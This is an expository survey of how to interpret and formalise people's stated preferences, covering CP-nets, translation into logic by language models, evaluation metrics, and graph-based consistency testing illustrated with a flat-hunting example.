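One person's preference statements may need different readings. Bienvenu and colleagues imagine a traveller who can buy an outward flight, a return flight, a hotel night and a book. The traveller prefers having both tickets to having neither, and having neither to having just one. Tickets cost so much more than the rest that these preferences override everything else, so they need the every-against-every reading. The traveller also wants the book whether or not the trip happens, and this preference holds ceteris paribus. A program that applied one reading to all these statements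 would get some of them wrong.

### CP-nets and CP-theories

The best-known formalism built on the ceteris paribus reading is the conditional preference network, or CP-net. It has one node for each feature, and an arrow from one feature to another if preferences over the second depend on the value of the first. The features with arrows into a node are its parents. Each node has a table that ranks the feature's values for every combination of its parents' values, and each ranking applies when all other features are equal.

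Suppose Dana prefers the centre, wants a garden there, and would rather have no garden in the outskirts, where there are plenty of parks. The CP-net has an arrow from location to garden, and its tables translate into

- c ▷ ¬c ‖ {g}
- c ∧ g ▷ c ∧ ¬g ‖ ∅
- ¬c ∧ ¬g ▷ ¬c ∧ g ‖ ∅

Together these give the complete ranking GC ≻ BC ≻ BO ≻ GO. The last two statements need no fixed features because they already mention both features. Under Dana's original wording of s4 and s5, the network would have no arrow and would leave GO and BC uncompared.

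A CP-net is compact because a feature with few parents needs only a small table, however many other features there are. On the other hand, it has no direct way to say that the garden matters more than the location. CP-theories add this. According to *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015), a CP-theory is a set of statements of the form

u : x ≻ x′ [W]

Here u is a condition on some of the features, x and x′ are different values of one further feature, and W is a set of features that may differ between the two outcomes. The remaining features must be equal. Bienvenu and colleagues write this as u ∧ x ▷ u ∧ x′ ‖ T, where T contains every feature that is neither in W nor mentioned in the statement.

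If W is empty, the statement is an ordinary ceteris paribus preference. If W contains all the other features and there is no condition, it is an every-against-every preference. Dana can put the garden first by stating s4 with location in W and s5 with W empty, which gives GC ≻ GO ≻ BC ≻ BO. If the W of each statement contains the other statement's feature, the original contradiction returns. Such conflicts can therefore come from the choice of W, and shrinking W may resolve them without removing a statement.

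In a CP-theory, a worsening swap is a change from one outcome to another that some statement ranks lower, such as losing the garden. One outcome is better than another if a series of these swaps leads from the first to the second. A still more general language has statements of the form p > q ‖ T, where p and q can give values to different features, so it can express "a garden rather than the centre" directly.

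### Conditions and exceptions

A condition can apply to the outcomes or to the preferences themselves. "In the centre, I prefer a garden" is about outcomes, so the condition goes on both sides, giving c ∧ g ▷ c ∧ ¬g. "If I prefer mild curry to hot, then I prefer hot to very hot" connects two preferences. Bienvenu and colleagues write it as an implication between preference statements, which is satisfied by any order that doesn't rank mild above hot.

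Statements with exceptions are harder to translate. Suppose Dana says "I prefer a garden to none, but in the outskirts I'd rather have none." Read ceteris paribus, the first half requires GO ≻ BO and the second requires BO ≻ GO. *A Non-Monotonic Logic for Specifying and Querying Preferences* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) reports that Bacchus and Grove criticised ceteris paribus preferences in 1996 because they thought such a pair of statements should be consistent.

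Dana's sentence is consistent under both the optimistic and pessimistic readings. Under the optimistic one, GC must be the single best outcome, and under the pessimistic one, BC must be the single worst. Someone who wants to keep the ceteris paribus reading can argue that the first half of the sentence was never meant to cover the outskirts, and translate that half as a preference for gardens in the centre. This is reasonable when the exception follows immediately. If it comes ten minutes later, a program can't easily distinguish an exception from a change of mind.

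Bacchus and Grove gave a second, harder example. Someone would like a cat, would like a dog, and doesn't want both, which is not a strange set of preferences. But the statements conflict under all four readings if they are translated as "a cat is better than no cat", "a dog is better than no dog" and "not having both is better than having both". Under the optimistic reading, for instance, the first two statements make having both pets the single best outcome, which the third contradicts.

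Boella and van der Torre respond with a minimal logic in which any set of stated preferences is consistent, and add a separate mechanism for drawing conclusions. The minimal logic removes false conflicts, but it also removes real ones.

Domshlak and Joachims instead give every feature value and every combination of values its own weight, and score an outcome by adding up the weights of the values and combinations it contains. "A cat is better than no cat" then requires only that the weight of "cat" exceed the weight of "no cat". A large negative weight on "cat and dog" can satisfy the third statement without violating the first two. Since the first statement alone wouldn't rank any complete outcomes, their program chooses the smallest weights that satisfy all the statements by a fixed margin. Having a cat then raises the score unless an exception applies. This comes close to what people seem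 to mean by a default, though the ranking depends partly on the rule for choosing weights.

### Statements that name only one thing

"Gardens are good" doesn't mention an alternative, so the translator has to supply one. The obvious choice is the absence of a garden, which turns the sentence into s4 and leaves the same four readings.

*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) defines two senses of desire that could be used here. A person strongly desires a garden if every outcome with a garden is better than every outcome without one. They desire a garden in the weaker sense if no outcome with a garden is among the worst. For a finite set of outcomes in a total preorder, the strong definition is the every-against-every reading of s4 and the weak one is the pessimistic reading.

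Under the weak definition, anyone who desires a garden also desires a garden beside a motorway, since having no garden is among the worst outcomes. If the person later says that a garden beside a motorway would be the worst thing of all, the two statements conflict under this definition, although a listener would take the second as an exception to the first. Strong desire avoids this inference, but any two strong desires for independent features conflict, as s4 and s5 do.

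"Gardens are good" also does not specify how gardens compare with other good things. If somebody praises both gardens and balconies, a program that stores the two as equally good adds a comparison that the person didn't make.

### Choosing a default

Ceteris paribus is the strongest candidate for the default reading of ordinary statements about features. *CP-nets* (2011) argues that such statements are intuitive for users of all types. This claim is not an experimental result, but the example of s4 and s5 supports it because people can want both a garden and a central location without contradicting themselves. The main drawbacks of this reading are that it leaves many pairs uncompared, handles exceptions badly, and makes consistency harder to test in the worst case.

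The every-against-every reading yields the most information from each sentence, and it suits preferences that override everything else. Bienvenu and colleagues give the example of a diner with a low tolerance for spice, who prefers any meal with a mild curry to any meal with a very hot one. This reading is too strong as a general default, because two wishes about independent features are enough to produce a conflict.

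The optimistic reading makes sense when the speaker can choose within the kind. Dana, who can view many flats and take the best, may care only about the best available flat with a garden. The best imaginable one could be a palace, so *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* also defines a "realistic" version, which compares only the outcomes the person considers most plausible. The pessimistic reading suits somebody who can't choose within the kind and wants to avoid the worst case, such as a tenant to whom a housing office will assign a flat.

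The wording of a preference statement often leaves its reading unclear. In a small crowdsourcing study by Patel, 56 people answered nine questions about the laptop they would like, and Patel found 535 preference expressions in their answers. About half were short answers or plain statements that could have either the every-against-every or the ceteris paribus reading. Another third were answers to questions about numbers, such as price, and fitted any reading. Most of the rest were explicit comparisons or conditionals, which Patel linked to the optimistic and pessimistic readings but could not tell which applied. Patel did not measure how accurate these classifications were.

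Some phrases still help identify the intended reading. Patel associates "all else equal" with ceteris paribus, intensifiers such as "extremely" with stronger readings, and "but" or "however" with the optimistic and pessimistic readings. A follow-up question can sometimes decide between the optimistic and pessimistic readings. If somebody prefers Windows to MacOS except on small laptops, Patel suggests asking whether a laptop with a third operating system would also be acceptable. If so, the optimistic reading applies, and otherwise the pessimistic one.

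Patel also analysed a French dialogue in which a person wanted a restaurant in the west of Paris, with exotic food that wasn't too spicy. The helper's first list ignored the location, and the person picked a Hungarian restaurant before noticing it was in the wrong part of the city. They then settled on a Russian one in the west. Under the every-against-every reading, Patel's translation of the person's wishes is inconsistent. Under each of the other three readings, the Russian restaurant represents the best outcome. The dialogue doesn't help to choose among those three readings, because the restaurant met all the stated wishes and any of the three would put it first.

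Before telling Dana that s4 and s5 contradict each other, a program can try the weaker ceteris paribus reading. It can likewise try a weaker reading when comparisons of single flats seem to conflict.

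## Translating with language models and checking the result

Working through the possible readings of a sentence by hand is feasible for three flats, but not for thousands of conversations. Language models can now do most of this work. Researchers use the term autoformalization for automatic translation from ordinary language into a formal language. For a preference statement, it involves five steps:

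1. Find the options. If Dana says "the one by the station", the translator has to work out that this means Birch.
2. Choose the relation that the wording supports, such as ≻ or ≽.
3. If the sentence compares kinds of option, choose a reading, such as ceteris paribus.
4. Write a formula that a solver can process. (A solver is a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together.)
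5. Check the formula against the sentence.

A model can do the first four steps in one response, but developers can find mistakes more easily if it reports each step separately.

A language model can translate the preferences and leave the ranking to a solver. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) reports that language models are unreliable at solving optimisation problems by internal reasoning, but can translate constraints and preferences into input for a solver. In *LAPPI* (2025), a language model talks with the user until vague wishes have become a well-defined problem, and a solver then finds the best solution.

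### Earlier extraction systems

Before large language models, programs found preferences with word lists and sentence patterns. Patel built a lexicon of preference words and a set of templates containing them. A match with a template identified a preference and suggested its formal reading. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they miss wording that nobody anticipated.

In *LLM-augmented Preference Learning from Natural Language*, Kang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) instead gave a language model a text and two options and asked which option the writer preferred. They used 7,199 single sentences from the web and 2,964 comparisons from a college admissions forum. Without additional training, GPT-4 and a large version of Llama 2 outperformed earlier systems on the longer forum comments.

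But the labels in these datasets are too coarse to build an order from. One sentence says golf is easier to pick up than baseball, and its label puts golf first, although a person can find golf easier and still prefer baseball. A forum comment recommends Berkeley if Duke is more expensive, but its label omits the condition. The forum data originally distinguished "equal preference" from "no preference", but the web sentences did not, so Kang and colleagues merged the two labels. Even a perfect score on the merged labels would therefore not show that a system can distinguish a tie from a missing comparison.

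### Measuring whether a formula is right

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) surveys translation into first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, properties and relations. It separates two tasks that most studies treat as one. In ontology extraction, the translator chooses a vocabulary, specifies what each symbol means and adds background assumptions. In logical translation, the translator expresses the sentence in that vocabulary.

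Mistakes in the vocabulary can be hard to see in any one formula. "Every student passed some exam" can be translated with a relation between students and exams, or with a single property, "passed some exam". Both translations are correct, but the second can't express which exam a student passed. Similarly, a translator that stores "cheap flat with a garden" as a single property can't apply a later statement about gardens to it.

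The background assumptions matter just as much for preferences. If the translator uses unrelated symbols for "better" and "at least as good", the solver can't infer A ≽ B from A ≻ B or detect the contradiction between A ≻ B and B ≻ A. The background assumptions therefore have to include the definition of ≻ in terms of ≽, as well as transitivity.

Many studies score a translation by comparing its text with a reference formula, which can be misleading for preferences. "A ≻ B" and "B ≺ A" mean the same thing but fail an exact match, while "A ≻ B" and "B ≻ A" contain the same symbols but mean opposite things. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving every system the same vocabulary, with each symbol's meaning, and using a solver to test whether the translation and the reference are logically equivalent. This test is all-or-nothing, so if the correct formula is A ≻ B, A ≽ B scores no better than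 B ≻ A.

Other studies avoid reference formulas by testing whether the right conclusions follow from the translated sentences. Brunello and colleagues warn that incorrect formulas can pass this test. For example, if a translator reversed every comparison, the argument "A is better than B, and B is better than C, so A is better than C" would still be valid after translation.

The reference formulas can also be wrong. The survey reports a high rate of ambiguous and incorrect formulas in parts of two datasets, FOLIO, which was written by experts, and MALLS, which was generated with GPT-4. These errors substantially distorted the measured performance of models. The survey nevertheless concludes that leading reasoning models translate well when given the vocabulary in advance.

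A small experiment on household energy use shows how much text similarity and accuracy can differ. Sanguinetti, Perniciano and colleagues (2025), in *From User Preferences to Optimization Constraints Using Large Language Models*, collected 26 Italian requests about appliances. Annotators marked the words that expressed a wish, and a model translated those words into a formula. For "I need hot water to be available from 7:00 to 8:30", the formula sets the heater to "on" throughout that period.

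The best model was an Italian version of Llama 3 given five worked examples. Its formulas scored 74.5 out of 100 for how closely their short character sequences matched those in the reference. It got 86% of the variables right (whether a request concerned running the appliance or its temperature) but only 43% of the conditions (when the request applies). Current models would probably do much better, but character overlap would still be a poor measure. The format also turns every wish into a requirement, so it can't record that somebody would like hot water at 7:00 but would accept 7:15.

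### Scoring strict preferences and ties separately

When a program produces a whole order, it can miss a strict preference, reverse one, or invent one where the person is indifferent. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, use two measures that treat these errors differently:

- Strict preference overlap is the share of the person's strict preferences that the program's order reproduces.
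- Kendall distance with penalty adds 1 for every pair that the two orders rank in opposite directions, and a smaller penalty p for every pair that one order ties and the other doesn't. Lower is better.

In their example, a user is choosing something for a rainy day. The user is indifferent between an umbrella and a raincoat, prefers both to a jacket, and prefers the jacket to a laptop or keys, which are tied. This order has eight strict preferences and two ties. The table applies the definitions, with p = ½, to the two orders in the example and to two extreme cases.

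| Program's order | Strict preference overlap | Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella ~ raincoat ≻ jacket ~ laptop ~ keys | 0.75 | 1 |
| Raincoat ≻ umbrella ≻ jacket ≻ laptop ≻ keys | 1 | 1 |
| All five tied | 0 | 4 |
| The user's order reversed | 0 | 8 |

The overlap measure gives the second order a perfect score even though it adds two unsupported preferences, and it gives the same score to an order that ties everything and one that reverses everything. The Kendall distance separates those extremes, but gives the first two orders the same score for opposite mistakes.

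In Karnysheva and colleagues' experiment, which method did better depended on the measure. Language models compared pairs drawn from 40 objects in 23 driving contexts, and the researchers compared the resulting orders with those of a hypothetical user. One method treated objects as tied when the answers about them formed a cycle. With GPT-4, it reproduced only 14% of the user's strict preferences, against 85% for a method that ranked objects by how many comparisons they won. Yet the first method had the better Kendall distance, 171 against 242 (lower is better). With Llama 2, it put nearly all the objects into a single tied group and still scored 177.

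These models are old, but the problem with the measure doesn't depend on the model. A missed strict preference loses only half a point, so a program can score well by tying almost everything. The merging method would tie all three flats if applied to Dana's original statements, which would hide the contradiction. An evaluation of a translator should report strict preferences and ties separately. It should also count comparisons the translator added that no statement supports. Neither measure counts these, because both assume that the person has a total preorder.

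### Ordering candidate formulas by strength

A model asked several times to translate the same sentence may produce formulas that are not equivalent. The obvious solution is to take the most common one, but frequency doesn't show whether a formula is too strong or too weak. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, arrange the candidates by logical strength instead. Their method has six steps:

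1. A language model writes several candidate formulas.
2. A solver groups equivalent candidates and draws an edge from each stronger candidate to every weaker one that it implies. The result is an entailment graph. The solver also adds "false" as the strongest candidate and "true" as the weakest.
3. For each edge from a stronger formula u to a weaker formula v, the solver computes two more formulas. The co-residual, v ∧ ¬u, describes the cases that v allows and u excludes. The residual, v ⇒ u, is the least one has to add to v to get u back.
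4. A downward search starts from the strongest candidates. It moves from u to v if the original sentence would be true in all the extra cases described by the co-residual. It ends at the sufficient frontier, the weakest candidates that guarantee the sentence.
5. An upward search starts from the weakest candidates and moves from v to u if the sentence implies the residual. It ends at the necessary frontier, the strongest candidates that the sentence guarantees.
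6. The program combines the frontiers to find the cases that satisfy the necessary side but not the sufficient side. Acar and Goldweber call the formula for these cases the ambiguity residue. If the context allows any such case, the sentence is still ambiguous, and the residue describes what a clarifying question should settle.

A language model makes the decisions in steps 4 and 5, one edge at a time, because the solver can't compare a formula with an English sentence. The program samples several answers and moves along an edge only if most of them are yes, so uncertainty stops the search early. The context, such as what prompted the sentence, affects these decisions but not the graph, so the program can reuse the graph.

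One of Acar and Goldweber's examples is a rule for Amazon's cloud services that requires logging for all the methods (types of request) of a web interface. Of ten candidate formulas, four required only that any methods present have logging. Three also required at least one method. These two versions differ only on interfaces with no methods. The service treats such interfaces as violations, so the most common formula was too weak.

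Suppose Dana says "I'd go for Ash over Birch", and the model proposes A ≻ B and A ≽ B. The solver draws an edge from A ≻ B to A ≽ B. The co-residual, (A ≽ B) ∧ ¬(A ≻ B), simplifies to A ~ B. The residual, (A ≽ B) ⇒ (A ≻ B), is true exactly when the flats are not tied. Both searches therefore depend on how Dana's sentence relates to a tie.

| Language model's judgement | Sufficient frontier | Necessary frontier | Ambiguity residue |
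|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence would be false if the flats tied | A ≻ B | A ≻ B | none |
| The sentence would be true if the flats tied | A ≽ B | A ≽ B | none |
| No majority for either | A ≻ B | A ≽ B | A ~ B |

The last row can arise if the model doesn't know whether Dana volunteered the remark or had to name a flat. Based on the residue, the question to ask is then whether Ash and Birch might be equally good.

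Which frontier to use depends on what the formula is for. A program that records facts about Dana and draws conclusions from them should use the necessary frontier, because it adds nothing to what Dana said. A program that checks whether a finished ranking satisfies Dana's sentence should use the sufficient frontier, because any ranking that passes is certain to satisfy the sentence. Acar and Goldweber's experiments needed formulas of the second kind.

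The method was tested on 64 safety rules. For 44 of these, all the candidates were equivalent, so the table shows results only for the other 20, judged against an expert's choice. Universal Self-Consistency asks a language model to pick the most representative candidate. The last method in the table asks about each candidate as a whole instead of about the edges.

| Method | Matches the expert | Safe but too strict | Too weak | Rejects every candidate |
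|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same model without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is the most informative comparison because it used the same model. It suggests that language models judge a small difference between two formulas more reliably than they judge whether a formula matches a whole sentence.

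Acar and Goldweber also gave a machine-checked proof that the selected formulas are safe if the language model never approves a false step, however poor the candidates are. In practice, the model sometimes approves false steps. It approved 30 steps in these 20 cases, and of the 23 that a solver could check, one was wrong. In a larger test with 152 statements, at least three of the selected formulas were too weak.

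The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates and judged the steps, so it could make the same mistake in both roles. If every candidate contains the same misreading, the graph has a single node, which indicates no ambiguity. Also, only eight of the 30 approved steps belonged to the upward search, which a program recording preferences would need, so less evidence supports it.

The current implementation also assumes, without checking, that the sentence being translated implies the weakest candidates. If Dana had to name a flat, her sentence may imply only "not B ≻ A", in which case the program would wrongly record A ≽ B. Adding the weakest defensible formula for the wording to the candidates would avoid this mistake.

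### Comparisons that nobody stated

Even when every formula is right, a language model may add comparisons when asked about the resulting order. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open-weight model OSS-120B. All four date from 2025, so the exact scores may not apply to newer models.

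The researchers wrote matching pairs of questions about the same set of preferences. The answer to a determined question follows from the stated preferences, for example by transitivity. A response to an undetermined question counted as correct only if it pointed out that no answer follows. Accuracy was much lower on undetermined questions and close to zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list, and largest when the model had to work out that the stated comparisons didn't determine the answer.

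The clearest pattern appeared when the models compared bundles of items. Suppose someone has ranked ten books and can take home either their first and tenth choices or their second and third. The ranking doesn't settle which pair they would prefer, because the first choice beats both books in the other pair, while the tenth loses to both. All four models nearly always decided such cases lexicographically, choosing the bundle with the best single item even when it had one item and the other had 20. Few of their responses identified this as an assumption, and giving credit for the ones that did barely changed the gap.

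This also matters for statements about features. If Dana has said only that a garden and a central location are both good, a model that ranks by the single best feature could put a flat with a garden in the outskirts above a central flat without one, which Dana's statements don't support.

On partial orders, the models made two opposite mistakes. To find out whether a is better than b, a model has to look for a chain of stated comparisons connecting them. When there was no chain, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro tended to give a definite answer anyway, for instance by counting how many items each option beat, or they rejected the input as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and declare items incomparable when a chain existed. As a result, they scored well on undetermined questions and poorly on determined ones.

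Changing the prompt helped only partly. When the researchers offered "not enough information" as a multiple-choice answer, Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised more of the undetermined cases, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet also began to choose it when an answer did follow. (Whether models know when to ask the user is a related question with its own tests.)

It is better to search for chains with a conventional solver, which does this quickly and without mistakes. If there is no chain between two options, the statements don't settle how they compare. The solver should not record the options as incomparable, because the person may have a definite preference that they haven't mentioned.

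### Keeping contradictions in the translation

Many systems return a rejected formula to the language model with an error message and ask for a correction. This works well for syntax errors, but it is risky when preferences contradict each other, because the easiest way to remove the contradiction is to change a preference that somebody stated.

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, study such loops without reference formulas. They use four criteria of correctness: every symbol must stand for something in the source, every formula must match its sentence, the translation must cover every claim, and the conclusion must follow from the stated premises. A proof checker tests whether the output is well formed, and language models judge the four criteria.

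A proof checker's acceptance of a translation is weak evidence that the translation preserves the source's meaning. A method called Reflexion used the checker's feedback to revise its translations of e-SNLI, a dataset of everyday inferences. The checker accepted 99.7% of the final translations, but only 66.3% both passed the checker and were judged faithful to the source by a separate language model.

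Xu and colleagues also prove that a revision loop can damage a correct translation only if some check wrongly rejects it first. The damage remains if no check covers the change, if the relevant check misses it, or if the loop gives priority to the proof checker. Their own loop had the last problem because it kept any revision that reduced the types of error found by the proof checker, so it accepted changes of meaning that the judges had already flagged.

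A loop that accepts only consistent translations will reject every correct translation of contradictory statements. With Dana's original statements, the model could respond to the rejection by weakening s1 from A ≻ B to A ≽ B. The formulas would then be consistent and all three flats would tie, although Dana said that Ash was better than Birch. A program should therefore settle the translation before it tests consistency, and not use the test to decide whether to accept the translation.

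Three further checks can catch a translator that removes a contradiction without saying so.

Paraphrasing back means turning each formula into an ordinary sentence and comparing it with what the person said. A ≽ B becomes "Ash is at least as good as Birch", which is visibly weaker than "I'd rather have Ash than Birch". The model that writes the paraphrase should be given only the formula, since otherwise it may copy the original wording. Brunello and colleagues describe a system that translates the paraphrase back into logic and uses a solver to compare the two formulas. That comparison alone would miss the error in Dana's case, because "at least as good" translates back into A ≽ B and the two formulas match.

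Sampling several translations reveals readings that vary between attempts. To look for tidying, a program can translate s1 both alone and together with s2 and s3. If it gets A ≻ B in the first case and A ≽ B in the second, the other statements have influenced the reading. This can be legitimate, as when a later sentence states an exception, but somebody should check it. Brunello and colleagues report that models from different families tend to make different errors, so agreement across families is stronger evidence than agreement between samples from one model.

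Tracing links each formula to the sentence, and preferably the exact words, it came from. A program can then list sentences that produced no formula and formulas with no source sentence. "I don't mind" may legitimately produce no constraint, but the program should record that decision so that nobody mistakes it for an omission. General assumptions such as transitivity belong in a separate list, because Dana never stated them.

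Solvers can often identify a group of formulas that can't all be true, and some systems use this to tell the language model which formulas to revise. If each formula is linked to its original sentence, the program can first check whether the formulas are faithful to those sentences. If A ≻ B, B ≽ C and C ≽ A all match what Dana said, retranslating them can remove the conflict only by misrepresenting one of the statements.

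## Testing a set of statements for consistency

Once every sentence has a formula, a program can test whether any order satisfies all of them. Trying each order is practical for Dana's three flats, which have 13 total preorders, but ten flats have more than 102 million. A faster test checks the statements directly instead of trying each order.

### Cycles with a strict arrow

A directed graph can represent the statements, with a point for each option and an arrow from X to Y for each statement that ranks X at least as high as Y. The arrow is weak (→) for X ≽ Y and strict (⇒) for X ≻ Y. A tie, X ~ Y, gives a weak arrow in each direction. A cycle is a route along the arrows that ends where it began. Some total preorder satisfies all the statements exactly when no cycle contains a strict arrow.

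The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced this condition in 1976. Gorno and Monteiro (2025) show in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that it is equivalent to several other conditions in the literature. One is that working out all the consequences of transitivity never cancels a strict preference.

Suzumura started from a single relation, which can't hold two contradictory statements. In *Revealed Invariant Preference*, Caradonna and Chambers (2024) instead use two relations, one for weak comparisons and one for strict ones, and test them together. A list of weak and strict arrows works the same way.

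Economists apply the same test to purchases. If a shopper buys one basket when another cost no more, the first gets a weak arrow to the second. If the other basket cost less, the arrow is strict. Economists call the rule that no cycle may contain a strict arrow the "generalized axiom of revealed preference". Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a shopper's purchases obey this rule, some continuous and increasing utility function explains them. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys results that build on his theorem.

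If the statements form a cycle with a strict arrow, no total preorder satisfies them, because the first option on the cycle would have to score higher than itself. No total preorder satisfied Dana's statements for the same reason.

Proving the converse requires constructing an order whenever there is no such cycle. *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri, 2002) builds this order in layers, starting from the top. X beats Y if a route leads from X to Y and none leads back. The top layer contains every option that nothing beats. The next layer contains every option that nothing beats once the top layer is removed, and so on until no options are left. Options in the same layer tie, and those in higher layers are better.

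This order satisfies every statement. For a strict arrow X ⇒ Y, no route leads from Y back to X, since that would complete a forbidden cycle, so X beats Y and is in a higher layer. For a weak arrow X → Y, either X beats Y or routes lead both ways. If routes lead both ways, the same options beat both X and Y, so they are in the same layer.

Lahiri's proof covers finite sets of options. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that any preorder, finite or infinite, extends to a total preorder that preserves its structure.

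### A fast algorithm

A program doesn't have to list the cycles. It can divide the options into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which a route leads from every member to every other. A cycle never leaves its component. Conversely, every arrow inside a component is part of some cycle, because a route leads from its end back to its start. This gives the following procedure:

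1. Draw the arrows.
2. Find the components. Tarjan's algorithm does this in a single pass, by following arrows and numbering the options until it meets one it has already numbered.
3. Check whether any strict arrow starts and ends in the same component. If one does, the statements are inconsistent.
4. Otherwise, treat each component as a tie and sort the components so that all the arrows between them point downwards.

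Suppose somebody says that Ash is better than Birch, that Birch and Cedar are equally good, and that Cedar is better than a fourth flat, Elm (E). The components are {A}, {B, C} and {E}. Neither strict arrow lies inside a component, so the program returns A ≻ B ~ C ≻ E.

This method takes time proportional to the number of options plus the number of arrows. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma developed it for purchase data in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*. Earlier programs first worked out every indirect comparison, which takes about n³ steps for n purchases. Their method takes about n² steps, so 1,000 purchases need roughly a million steps instead of a billion. It still has to compare prices for every pair of purchases, whereas a list of preference statements already supplies the arrows.

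The order from step 4 often contains comparisons that nobody made. If Dana says only that Ash is better than Birch and better than Cedar, the program still has to place Birch and Cedar relative to each other. To find what consistent statements imply, the program should look for routes. X ≽ Y follows if a route leads from X to Y, and X ≻ Y follows if such a route contains a strict arrow.

### Extracting a conflict

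Knowing only that the statements are inconsistent doesn't help Dana much, so the program should also list the ones that clash. Once it has found a strict arrow X ⇒ Y inside a component, it can find the shortest route from Y back to X by checking the options one step from Y, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches X. The statements along that route, together with X ≻ Y, form a conflict. The shortest route never visits an option twice, so removing any one statement breaks the cycle and leaves a chain that some order satisfies.

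For Dana's original statements, the arrows are A ⇒ B from s1, B → C from s2 and C → A from s3. All three flats are in one component, which contains the strict arrow. The shortest route from B back to A is B → C → A, so the program reports s1, s2 and s3. If Dana had also said that Cedar was better than Elm, the program would not report that statement, because no route leads back from Elm.

If Dana adds "Birch is at least as good as Ash", the shortest route back is a single step, and the program reports only this statement and s1. Two statements are easier to check than three, but withdrawing the new one wouldn't resolve the original conflict, so the program has to repeat the test after every change.

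### When options may be incomparable

If all the statements have the form X ≽ Y, X ≻ Y or X ~ Y, allowing incomparability makes no difference to the test, as with Dana's original statements.

Consistency with a total preorder differs from consistency with a partial preorder because some statements rule out comparisons. On its strongest reading, "I can't compare Ash and Cedar" means that neither A ≽ C nor C ≽ A holds. No total preorder satisfies this, but a partial preorder can, unless the other statements imply a comparison between the two flats.

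To test such statements, the program records X ≽ Y whenever a route leads from X to Y, and X ≽ X for every option. The result is the transitive closure, which Gorno and Monteiro define as the smallest preorder containing all the original comparisons. Every preorder that fits the statements must include this closure, so if the closure compares a forbidden pair, no preorder fits. If it compares no forbidden pair and no strict arrow has a return route, the closure itself fits.

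Suppose Dana keeps s1 and s2 but replaces s3 with "I can't compare Ash and Cedar". The route A ⇒ B → C gives A ≽ C, so these three statements also conflict. The program finds the conflict by searching for the shortest route between the forbidden pair. It must run a separate search for each such pair, whereas the component method handles all the strict arrows at once.

Weak denials such as "not B ≻ A" need one more rule. If a route leads from B to A, the program must add the arrow A → B, because otherwise B would be strictly better than A. It repeats this until no more arrows need adding, then checks the strict arrows and forbidden pairs. If s1 means just "not B ≻ A" and s3 just "not A ≻ C", the only arrow is B → C and the rule adds nothing. The program returns an order in which Birch is better than Cedar and Ash is incomparable with both, one of the three partial preorders that fit this reading.

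Semiorders need a different test from the cycle condition. Gorno and Monteiro point out that the condition is too strict for semiorders because a chain of ties can connect an option to one that is clearly worse.

### Statements about features

General statements can also form cycles, which may be harder to notice. Suppose Dana makes four conditional statements, read ceteris paribus. As before, G means a garden, B bare (no garden), C the centre and O the outskirts.

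| What Dana says | Comparison |
|---|---|
| "With a garden, I'd rather be in the outskirts." | GO ≻ GC |
| "In the centre, I'd rather have a garden." | GC ≻ BC |
| "Without a garden, I'd rather be in the centre." | BC ≻ BO |
| "In the outskirts, I'd rather not have a garden." | BO ≻ GO |

The induced preference graph has a point for every outcome and an arrow for every comparison that the statements produce. Here it consists of one four-step cycle:

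GO ≻ GC ≻ BC ≻ BO ≻ GO

No order satisfies all four statements, although any three are consistent. No two statements contradict each other directly, because Dana has exactly one preference about gardens in each location and exactly one about location in each case, with or without a garden. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) uses an example with this structure to show that checking each feature separately isn't enough to establish consistency.

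Two features can depend on each other without causing a conflict. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. Both matching meals are better than both mismatched ones, but neither matching meal is ranked above the other, so the preferences don't form a cycle.

Indifference can create a conflict even if the dependence runs in only one direction. Suppose Dana keeps the first and third statements in the table but replaces the other two with "I don't mind whether there's a garden". If the program translates this as a tie between any two flats that differ only in having a garden, it gets

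GO ≻ GC ~ BC ≻ BO ~ GO

which is again a cycle with strict steps. *CP-nets* gives an example of the same kind and suggests that such a person wants the two features to match, without intending to rank one matching pair above the other. For Dana, the program can also try the weaker reading of "I don't mind", which imposes no constraint. The cycle then disappears.

### Why the general test is hard

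The component algorithm also works on an induced graph. Its running time is linear in the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of features, since n yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ outcomes. A ceteris paribus preference for a garden produces one arrow for every combination of the other features, so with 20 features this single sentence produces 524,288 arrows among 1,048,576 outcomes.

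Goldsmith and colleagues prove that testing the consistency of a CP-net is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

Searching for a cycle is difficult because the chain of improvements may be very long. The search needs little memory, since it has to store only the starting outcome and the current one. Goldsmith and colleagues prove hardness by turning planning problems into preference statements. An action that changes one feature under certain conditions becomes a conditional preference for the changed value, and a plan becomes a chain of improvements. One of their constructions includes a counter that goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of values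 for n features, so a chain can have exponentially many steps.

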